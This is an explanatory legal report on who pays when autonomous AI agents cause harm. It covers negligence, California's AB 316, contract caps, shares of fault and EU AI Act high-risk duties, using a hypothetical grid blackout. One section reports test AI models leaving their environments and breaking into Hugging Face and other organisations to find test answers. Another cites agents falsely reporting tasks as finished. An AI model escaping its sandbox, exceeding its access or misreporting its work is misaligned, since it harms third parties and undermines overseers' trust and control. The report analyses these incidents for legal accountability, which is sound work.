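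If the difficulty lies in the science itself, the taskforce suggests that courts might draw on *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). The claimants had worked with asbestos for several employers, and doctors could not determine whose asbestos had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer's breach had materially increased the risk. Courts have so far applied this exception only to personal injury, so the patient's family has a better chance of using it than the factories.

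A defendant might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, just as a criminal's decision to use a knife usually breaks the chain between the knife's manufacturer and the harm. The taskforce instead compares an autonomous AI to a child. Courts do not usually treat a child's act as breaking the chain, even if it was deliberate.

### What a reasonable company should foresee

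Foreseeability is probably the most important limit on negligence liability for an agent's autonomous acts. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's conclusion that the developer, the deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

Foreseeability depends largely on how broadly a court describes the act. Almost anyone could foresee that a switching agent might open the wrong switch because of bad data, but hardly anyone could foresee the exact steps that led it to do so in a particular case. English courts generally require only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not its precise details, which favours the claimant. But Mandagere adds that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict.

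Pinsent Masons reads the statement to mean that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman points to the taskforce's concession that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the law. Both readings have some force, because more autonomy leaves fewer people between the developer and the harm but also makes particular acts harder to predict. Published accident reports should gradually weaken the defence that a failure was unforeseeable, since a company cannot easily claim this after its competitors have reported the same failure.

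### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, and would cover the developer, the integrator and the distributor in the blackout case.

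The statute leaves every other defence intact, so defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that an earlier version might exclude this evidence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee also stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their case.

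In the blackout case, therefore, the integrator may argue that no reasonable integrator would have expected the agent to open the switch, or that the distributor's map was to blame, but not that the agent acted by itself and nobody else is responsible. Courts will have to distinguish the argument about what was foreseeable from the forbidden one, which is similar.

The committee knew of no defendant that had escaped liability by blaming an AI's autonomy. Its example of an attempt is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. It reasoned that a company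 is responsible for what is on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot provides it. That reasoning is hard to fault, although the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts.

### Is an agent like an employee?

Under vicarious liability, employers have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If this applied to AI agents, the patient's family would no longer have to prove that someone made a careless decision about buying, testing or supervising the agent. It would only have to show that the agent switched the line in a way that would have been careless in a human dispatcher, and the distributor would pay however well it had prepared.

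There are decent arguments for comparing AI agents to employees. A company gives an agent tasks, controls its working conditions and profits from its work, much as it does with staff. If companies were liable for harm caused by their employees but not by their agents, they might reduce their liability by replacing people with software. *Employed Algorithms* (2023), an article by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis that Herbosch cites, develops a labour model of corporate liability for AI.

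English courts would probably refuse to impose vicarious liability for an AI system's actions. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another person committed, and Whittaker explains that an AI system cannot commit such a wrong because it is not a legal person. A court would also need a standard of care for the agent itself, and a human dispatcher is a questionable model for software that works much faster and makes different mistakes. *Moffatt* does not support vicarious liability for AI, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for its own information and did not treat the chatbot as an employee.

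Vicarious liability still applies to the mistakes of people who work with the agent. If the human supervisor carelessly ignores an alarm, the distributor is liable for that mistake.

Non-delegable duties are the closest English law comes to the employer comparison. A company cannot discharge such a duty merely by giving the work to someone competent. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it had bought, even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is also non-delegable. If an agent switched on a power line while the distributor's own crew was repairing it, any workers it injured could rely on that duty. Household customers have no equivalent established rule.

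### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI companies' agents caused harm that no person seems to have intended. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI identified its models as the intruders. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills with some normal restrictions reduced. The models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. They reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models.

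Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered three other organisations' systems during tests, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). Meta reported a similar incident.

A person who deliberately broke into other networks would probably have committed a crime. But the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, requires intent. Tucker reports that some legal experts expect any criminal case to face an extremely high burden, because the models acted autonomously and nothing suggests that anyone designed them to do this. Victims can also sue for their losses under the act, but they too must prove an intentional violation. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them,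 without anyone being liable under current law.

Negligence does not require that a person chose the harmful act. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that accountability would depend on what the companies knew and what guardrails they had, and compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. The common law is traditionally harsher on tiger keepers than this comparison suggests, because it makes them strictly liable even if the cage was locked.

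The first lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law rather than of negligence. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint, dated 29 September, by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal non-profit. The complaint cites AB 316 to exclude the argument that the agents acted on their own. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

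AB 316 may help the non-profit less than it hopes. The computer-crime provision requires proof that the defendant acted "knowingly", and AB 316 removes a defence without supplying that proof. AB 316 also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the non-profit is not the company whose systems the agents entered. InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic можуть опинитися під судом через атаки ШІ* (2026) reported in August that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had said he did not intend to sue.

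As of mid-October, the official response had been limited. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the breach of Hugging Face and a later one at an Australian government health website led to an inquiry by California's attorney general but no criminal charges. Stanciuc reports that a White House group told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. A Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking.

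A hacked company might not recover its main costs through a negligence claim. These may be the costs of investigating the break-in and replacing credentials, which a court could treat as pure economic loss.

### Why the factories probably recover nothing

The factories in the blackout case have the same problem on a larger scale, because all of their €6 million loss is purely economic.

In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), the English Court of Appeal limited the damages a steel factory could recover for a power cut. Contractors digging up a road had damaged a cable, and the factory lost power for more than 14 hours. The court awarded £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for four more batches the factory could have made if the power had stayed on, although the same carelessness caused all three losses.

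American courts often reach the same result. Herbosch cites an American Law Institute restatement under which no one has a general duty to avoid causing others economic loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a leak from a gas storage site drove thousands of residents from their homes. AB 316 does not change this, because it removes a defence without creating a new duty.

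The usual justification for the rule is the fear of unlimited claims, as in EU product liability. Its weakness is that it can treat very similar losses differently, as it did with the steel. If the factories in the blackout had had metal in their furnaces when the agent opened the switch, they could have claimed for that metal.

Under the English rule, the distributor would face no negligence claim for the largest loss in the blackout. French law has no general exclusion of pure economic loss, so a French factory could try to prove that its lost output was a certain and direct result of the distributor's fault. Where the exclusion applies, a factory would need a contract that covers the loss or some special undertaking by the defendant, and many utilities have further protection from ordinary negligence claims.

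In the trading case, the rule covers every loss, and most of the investors who traded at distorted prices have no contract with the bank.

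## How a loss is divided between developer, integrator and operator

The law first determines what each company owes the victims of the blackout. A company that has paid more than its share can then claim against the others, so a judgment for the victims would not settle which company finally bears the cost. Contracts that the companies signed before the accident may change the result of those claims, usually in the supplier's favour.

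### Shares of fault

Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole sum from any one of the liable parties. The EU's product liability directive applies this rule to the integrator and the developer if both are liable. National laws in Europe commonly extend it to a company that negligently caused the same damage, such as the distributor.

Some American states apply joint and several liability, which makes each defendant liable for the whole award. Others make each defendant pay only its own share, and others make a defendant liable for the whole award only if its fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. The difference can be large. In an example from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury can collect $99,000 under joint and several liability from a defendant who is also 1% at fault.

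That example relies on comparative fault, under which a court assigns each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the damages by the victim's share. A few states, including Maryland, keep an older rule that bars the claim if the victim was at fault at all.

Recourse is the claim that a party who has paid the victim brings against others who share responsibility. English courts divide the sum as they find just and equitable, without a formula, considering both how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the harm.

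### A claim for €1 million

Suppose a court awards the ventilator patient's family €1 million. It finds the developer and the integrator liable for a defective product and the distributor liable for negligence. It sets the developer's share at 20%, the integrator's at 30% and the distributor's at 50%. The figures are illustrative.

Under joint and several liability, the family can demand the full €1 million from the distributor. The distributor can then recover €200,000 from the developer and €300,000 from the integrator. If each company owed only its own share, the final division would be the same, but the family would have to collect three payments.

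The two rules produce different results if the integrator is bankrupt and pays nothing.

| Situation | Developer bears | Integrator bears | Distributor bears | Family goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | €200,000 | €300,000 | €500,000 | Nothing |
| Integrator bankrupt, each owes only its own share | €200,000 | Nothing | €500,000 | €300,000 |
| Integrator bankrupt, joint and several liability | About €285,700 | Nothing | About €714,300 | Nothing |

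The last row shows the result if the law divides the missing €300,000 between the other two companies in proportion to their shares (20 to 50). A California court used this method in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), turning shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80%. Nguyen and colleagues find it much more common in modern American law than an equal split, which here would add €150,000 to each company's bill. Without any such rule, the company that paid the family could have to bear the whole €300,000.

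Joint and several liability therefore makes the other two companies, rather than the family, bear the integrator's share of the loss if it goes bankrupt. This matters for AI agents because an integrator may be a young company with few assets, while its customer is a utility that cannot easily go out of business.

### What the contracts change

Contracts for AI models and business software typically cap liability, often at about what the customer paid over the previous year. They also tend to exclude lost profits and disclaim any promise that the product is free of errors. Either party can give the other an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

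The security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024, describes its usual terms in *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of an annual report it filed in March 2026. It typically warrants that its cloud services will perform "in a manner consistent with general industry standards" and materially as its online documentation describes. It generally indemnifies customers against claims that its products infringe intellectual property rights, and has agreed to other indemnities from time to time. On their own, the usual terms would indemnify a distributor if another software company sued it over copied code, but not if a family sued it over a death.

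A liability cap can change how the €1 million is divided even when every company is solvent. Suppose the distributor's contract caps the integrator's total liability to it at €100,000. After paying the family, the distributor recovers €200,000 from the developer but only €100,000 from the integrator, and bears the remaining €700,000 itself.

The cap does not bind the family, who never signed the contract. If they collect the million from the integrator instead, the integrator recovers the other companies' shares and bears its full €300,000 share. To avoid that, the integrator would need an indemnity from the distributor, which would raise the distributor's final cost to €800,000.

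Liability caps matter even more for the operator's own losses. The distributor could recover at most €100,000 of the €2 million damage to its transformers. In the trading case, a supplier that charged the bank €500,000 a year and capped its liability at that amount would owe less than 1% of the €90 million loss.

Large utilities and banks can sometimes negotiate higher liability caps, and the law limits some contract terms. In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. For other losses caused by negligence, a court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion, although the Act exempts many international supply contracts.

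Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can agree by contract to give up recourse against a small company that supplied a faulty software component, but large model developers do not qualify. Reed Smith advises companies throughout the supply chain to review their contracts, indemnities and insurance because of the directive.

### Delta's attempt to get past a cap

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike update. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that Delta puts its cost at $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected the court to reject the case or limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars".

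The main obstacle for Delta is its June 2022 agreement with CrowdStrike. According to NBC Philadelphia, the agreement limits CrowdStrike's liability and caps damages, and CrowdStrike argued that Delta was trying to evade it. CrowdStrike also relied on Georgia's version of the rule against tort claims for pure economic loss.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to continue with claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass. Gross negligence in Georgia means a failure to take even slight care, and courts there generally do not let a contract excuse it. According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, the judge let the gross negligence claim go forward because Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. In the trespass claim, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike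 installed an unauthorised backdoor in Delta's systems.

Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents the ruling as less favourable to the airline and suggests that the contract will still cap any damages. The judge had to assume at that stage that Delta's allegations were true, so her ruling does not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. In March 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

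The distributor could use a similar argument against the integrator if the integrator had never run its agent with an out-of-date map. Ordinary carelessness in a long testing programme would probably not be enough to set aside the liability cap.

Meanwhile, Delta faces claims from its own passengers. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that they may pursue some previously dismissed claims against the airline. Passengers also sued CrowdStrike, but according to the company, a federal court held that a law on airline deregulation overrode their state-law claims, even though CrowdStrike is not an airline. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the CrowdStrike suit in May 2026.

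Judging by its accounts, CrowdStrike, the supplier, appears to have borne little of the loss so far. Over two financial years it recorded about $178 million of expenses from the incident after expected insurance payments, roughly a third of what Delta alone says it lost. It described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial, and its insurance covers them. Some airline losses fell on the airlines' own insurers. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven insurers paid United's claim and that United is suing another over a $5 million share.

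### Where jurors put the AI's blame

The shares of fault are given in the €1 million example, but in American trials a jury often has to decide them. Jurors may blame the AI system itself, which the law does not allow, so Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment in 2026 to see where such blame goes.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They trained the participants in a simplified legal test of fault and assigned each of them two of four invented cases. In one case, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. The other cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript.

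Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that supplied it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person, and divided the fault again without it. In the last round, they learned the rules on who pays and saw a calculator convert their percentages into dollars as they typed.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. Overall, 97 of the 389 valid answers did so. Participants blamed the AI more often in the two cases where its supplier had helped to cause the harm. Whether they blamed it depended little on how human they considered the AI systems they used every day.

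When the AI could no longer be blamed, 71 of the 97 answers moved some of the blame to people other than its supplier. The victim alone received more in 23 answers, the user alone in 31 and both in 17. Some of this shift may come from people scaling up everyone's share to bring the total back to 100%. Even so, in 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or the user received more blame than scaling alone would give them. One participant had given the victim 10%, the supplier 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the participant gave the victim 25%, the supplier 30% and the user 45%, so the supplier's share fell by 10 percentage points when its own product was removed.

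The last round tested whether people adjust their findings when a percentage point can decide who pays. Two of the four rules could bar the victim's claim because of the victim's own fault, and the other two could make the supplier liable for the user's share as well. After learning about such a rule, participants crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not heard of it. None of the rules had a statistically clear effect by itself, but together they shifted 3.9% of answers towards the victim (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 7.6 percentage points).

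Participants who crossed a threshold and explained why usually gave a new argument about the facts rather than mentioning the money. One raised the supplier's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the supplier had assured the user the data would be safe, although the case description contained no such assurance.

The experiment is good evidence that blame for an AI system does not automatically go to its supplier. It is weaker evidence that real juries ignore thresholds, because participants decided alone and without lawyers. For the rule that bars a victim who is even slightly at fault, only 23% of answers started within the range the researchers had chosen as close to the threshold.

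In the blackout case, the distributor resembles the user in the experiment, so a jury might shift blame from the agent to the distributor. That would hurt the family less than it would hurt many victims of consumer AI, because a utility can usually pay. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would help victims when a user cannot pay, but not when jurors blame the victims themselves.

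Whether a party reaches a liability threshold can also depend on whether a court adds another party's fault to its own. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The appeals court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A court could not do this with an AI agent, because an agent has no share of fault.

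In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a jury divided fault between a driver and the maker of his partly automated car. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida when he reached for his dropped phone, drove through a junction and hit two people standing beside a parked car, killing one of them. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

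The driver in that case had plainly stopped watching the road, so the verdict is weak evidence of how fault would be divided when a supervisor watches attentively and still misses a problem. But it shows that a manufacturer can owe large damages even with a minority share of the fault.

### Who chose the harmful step

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes allocating liability according to who planned and controlled the harmful step. If a person controls the AI at every step, as with a calculator, ordinary product liability would apply. If the AI pursues an aim nobody gave it, the user would not be responsible and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

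Most difficult cases lie between these two, where the person and the agent share the planning. When a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would look first to the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for approval.

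When the agent recommends an action and a person carries it out, Yao compares the person to a professional who relies on a consultant. The person has to check the advice, but the developer may be liable if the system hid its sources or its uncertainty.

To classify a step, a court would use the agent's log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller steps connect that goal to the harmful step? Did the agent have permission for the step? Did it do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

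In the blackout case, the answer to all four questions is probably yes. The agent pursued the distributor's goal by permitted means but had the wrong map. The dispute would therefore concern the missing confirmation step, which the integrator could have built and the distributor could have demanded. Yao's method identifies that choice but does not determine whether a party's share of the loss should be 30% or 50%. It works better in the trading case, where the agent exceeded a limit that someone had set.

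The contractor comparison is also imperfect because a human contractor can pay for a bad choice of method, whereas an agent cannot, and the developer that pays in its place did not choose the method. Yao accepts that a user who knowingly grants broad powers, as an infrastructure company often would, may bear part of the fault. Nobody has yet tested the framework against a body of court decisions.

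Governments have so far been little more precise. In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents. Solicitors Journal reports that the paper reached no firm conclusions but found that contract and negligence law, with some adaptation, could handle many cases. Contracts can allocate responsibility within a supply chain but are less useful to outside victims. The paper also discusses strict liability, by analogy with dangerous activities. Some contributors valued the certainty it would give victims, while others worried that it would discourage the use of agents and treat careful and careless companies alike.

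Nguyen and colleagues describe a Colorado law, effective from 1 January 2027, that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies only to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law about important decisions that automated systems materially influenced, so it would not cover a blackout.

### The supervisor in the crumple zone

In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but the operator in a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it.

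A control-room supervisor could easily end up in this position. Suppose the distributor requires approval for every switching plan, but the supervisor sees only the agent's summary and the same out-of-date map. The supervisor has no practical way to detect the error, yet the record shows that a named person approved the plan.

As the supervisor's employer, the distributor would normally pay for the mistake. On the €1 million claim, every percentage point of fault that a court moves from the agent's makers to the supervisor costs the distributor €10,000. The distributor's payment does not protect the supervisor from dismissal or prosecution. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

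Research is mixed on whether people generally blame the human more than the machine. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

Detailed logs can help a supervisor by showing how long the plan was on the screen, what warnings appeared with it and how many other approvals the supervisor handled that night. If the supervisor approved hundreds of plans, each within seconds, and never had time to examine one, a court has good reason to blame whoever designed the arrangement. The court still needs witnesses and experts to establish what the supervisor understood and whether a reasonable person would have noticed the problem, because the log cannot show either.

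Investigators of the blackout would need to compare the agent's log with independent records from the switches, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks and found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

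Yao also points out that the companies most likely to face liability often control the logs. Yao would require records that reveal tampering, and would let courts draw inferences against a company whose records are missing or selective. In the blackout case, the integrator may have decided what the agent recorded, while the distributor decided how long to keep it. If the records were incomplete, a court would have to find out which company caused the gap before holding it against either.

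## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk agents

The companies in the blackout case may also have to answer to a public authority for how they built and ran the agent. In the EU, the main law is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, regulates general-purpose models, and sets its most detailed duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. For infrastructure agents, those duties begin on 2 December 2027.

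Under the Act, the provider is the company that places an AI system on the market under its own name, which in the blackout case is the integrator. The Act does not define an agent, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out. The July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that test AI products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

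### Which grid agents are high-risk

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two routes by which an AI system can become high-risk. The first covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, if an outside body has to assess the product. This could include AI inside the patient's ventilator. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and would normally apply to a grid agent.

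Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components used in running electricity, gas, water and heating supplies, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure such as cloud computing centres. Before the amendments, a safety component was a component that fulfilled a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of persons or property. The Act did not explain what a safety function was.

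The amendments keep both alternatives but define the safety function. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

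An integrator might therefore sell a switching agent purely as a way to reduce energy losses and claim the exclusion. But if the agent can cut power to a patient on a ventilator by opening the wrong switch, its failure endangers health, and Article 6(1b) seems to bring it back into the high-risk category. The new definition probably helps makers of forecasting tools more than makers of agents that act.

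The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would narrow point 2 further. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft requires the system to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly and lists six ways of doing so, such as detecting dangerous situations, limiting harm and supervising another safety system. The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples that suggest which electricity systems might count as high-risk and which might not. The last two rows of the table are not among these examples.

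| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts energy demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns the control room of a coming outage | No | It does not act itself and is one precaution among several |
| Looks only for cyber intrusions | No | Cybersecurity tools do not count as safety components |
| Flags anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
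| Guards the site with cameras, radar or drone control | Yes | It directly protects the infrastructure |
| Switches lines to isolate faults | Probably | It protects people and equipment |
| Switches lines to reduce energy losses | Arguably | Its purpose is efficiency, but its failure could endanger life |

Some exclusions depend on the system being unable to act. For instance, the Commission leaves out patrol robots in heating plants because they can detect problems but cannot intervene. An agent that opens and closes switches should therefore be in scope, like the Commission's example of a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights.

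The integrator has one good counterargument, based on *Recital 55* in the Act's preamble, which describes infrastructure safety components as systems that provide direct protection but are "not necessary" for the infrastructure to function. If the distributor depends on the agent for everyday switching, the integrator could argue that the agent is part of the grid's normal operation, not a safety component. On that reading, a distributor could take an agent out of the high-risk class by relying on it more, which makes little sense. A court could avoid that result because the Act's binding definition of a safety component doesn't include the "not necessary" condition.

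The examples also conflict in places. The Commission includes a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, but excludes one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check. An integrator could describe the same software either way.

### Does the operator have to be a "critical entity"?

According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines would add the condition that an infrastructure system is high-risk only if its operator is a critical entity, a status that member states assign under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. To qualify, an operator must provide an essential service and operate in the member state, and member states also consider the effects of an incident (DLA Piper, 2026). The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local distributor.

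Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, according to Industrial Cyber's *EU Commission publishes list identifying critical entities for key sectors*. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) reported in May that many utilities did not yet have critical-entity status. An operator does not have to tell its supplier whether it has this status, but it can demand high-risk compliance in its procurement documents.

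Modulos, which sells compliance software, doubts that the text of the Act supports this condition, and the doubt seems justified. The Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any asset or network necessary for an essential service, whether or not anyone has designated its owner. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission still had to adopt a final version after its consultation closed on 23 July 2026. An integrator that relies on the draft risks a national authority or court reading the Act differently.

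The draft is stricter about agents made of several parts. Modulos quotes a passage that treats linked components, including agentic systems, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. So the integrator could not avoid the rules by selling the map reader, the planner and the switching module separately. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because directly protecting a grid goes beyond such tasks.

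### Why the trading agent is outside

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive and NIS2 both include banking and financial markets among their critical sectors, but point 2 of Annex III does not. Finance appears in Annex III only in point 5, which covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for their life and health insurance, so it does not cover trading agents.

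This is because the high-risk class is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A wrong credit decision can keep someone from getting a home, whereas the trading agent's 20 minutes of unintended orders cost investors money but decided nothing about a particular person. The size of the loss does not affect the classification, so the bank could lose €90 million through an agent that the Act does not treat as high-risk. Financial regulation and the developer's duties for the underlying model would still apply.

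### What the provider must do

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against measures defined in advance. For a switching agent, an out-of-date map is one such risk. The integrator would need to show how it reduced that risk, perhaps by blocking switching commands when the map is too old.

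Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can trace its operation and identify risks. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. The Act does not specify every detail of an agent's log, and a log that lists only switching commands might not show investigators the map the agent used.

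Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that supervisors can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override it and stop it safely. An approval screen that hides the age of the map a plan is based on would be hard to defend under this rule. The rule could therefore help a supervisor who is blamed for approving a plan that nobody could have checked.

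Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings as far as possible, and it must resist attempts to manipulate it or its training data. The Act sets no numerical error rate. Technical standards are supposed to make such requirements concrete, and a main reason the rules were postponed is that these standards were late.

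These requirements fit poorly with software whose behaviour changes after release. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is useful for a grid agent because it can gain new powers whenever someone connects another tool.

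The integrator assesses its own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside testing bodies currently examine only biometric systems, so the provider of a switching agent declares its own product compliant. An authority may not examine it closely until something goes wrong.

### What the operator must do

Article 26 sets out the distributor's duties. It must:

- use the agent according to the provider's instructions;
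- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose;
- monitor the agent and keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- suspend use and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk, even when used as instructed.

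The duty on input data applies most directly to the blackout. If the distributor maintains the network map, an authority could argue that an outdated map is not relevant data for switching today's grid. The words "relevant" and "representative" seem broad enough to cover a map, though the distributor would argue that they were written for datasets like those used in training.

An electricity distributor that noticed odd switching in the weeks before the blackout and kept the agent running might breach the duty to suspend use, and the same facts could support a negligence claim. Keeping the logs for six months may not be enough, since a family has years to sue.

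### How a company becomes the provider by changing the system

A company that builds an agent in-house and puts it into service under its own name is the provider from the start. Under Article 25, an operator, integrator or other company takes on the provider's duties for someone else's system if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

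The distributor might buy an agent to draft switching plans and later give it control of the switches. If the drafting tool was not high-risk, this new purpose makes it high-risk, and the distributor takes on all the provider's duties, including the technical documentation. Those duties are hard to meet for a utility that never saw how the agent was built. The same change could make the distributor a manufacturer under product liability law.

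The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply a model or component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with that system's provider on what information and technical access they will give.

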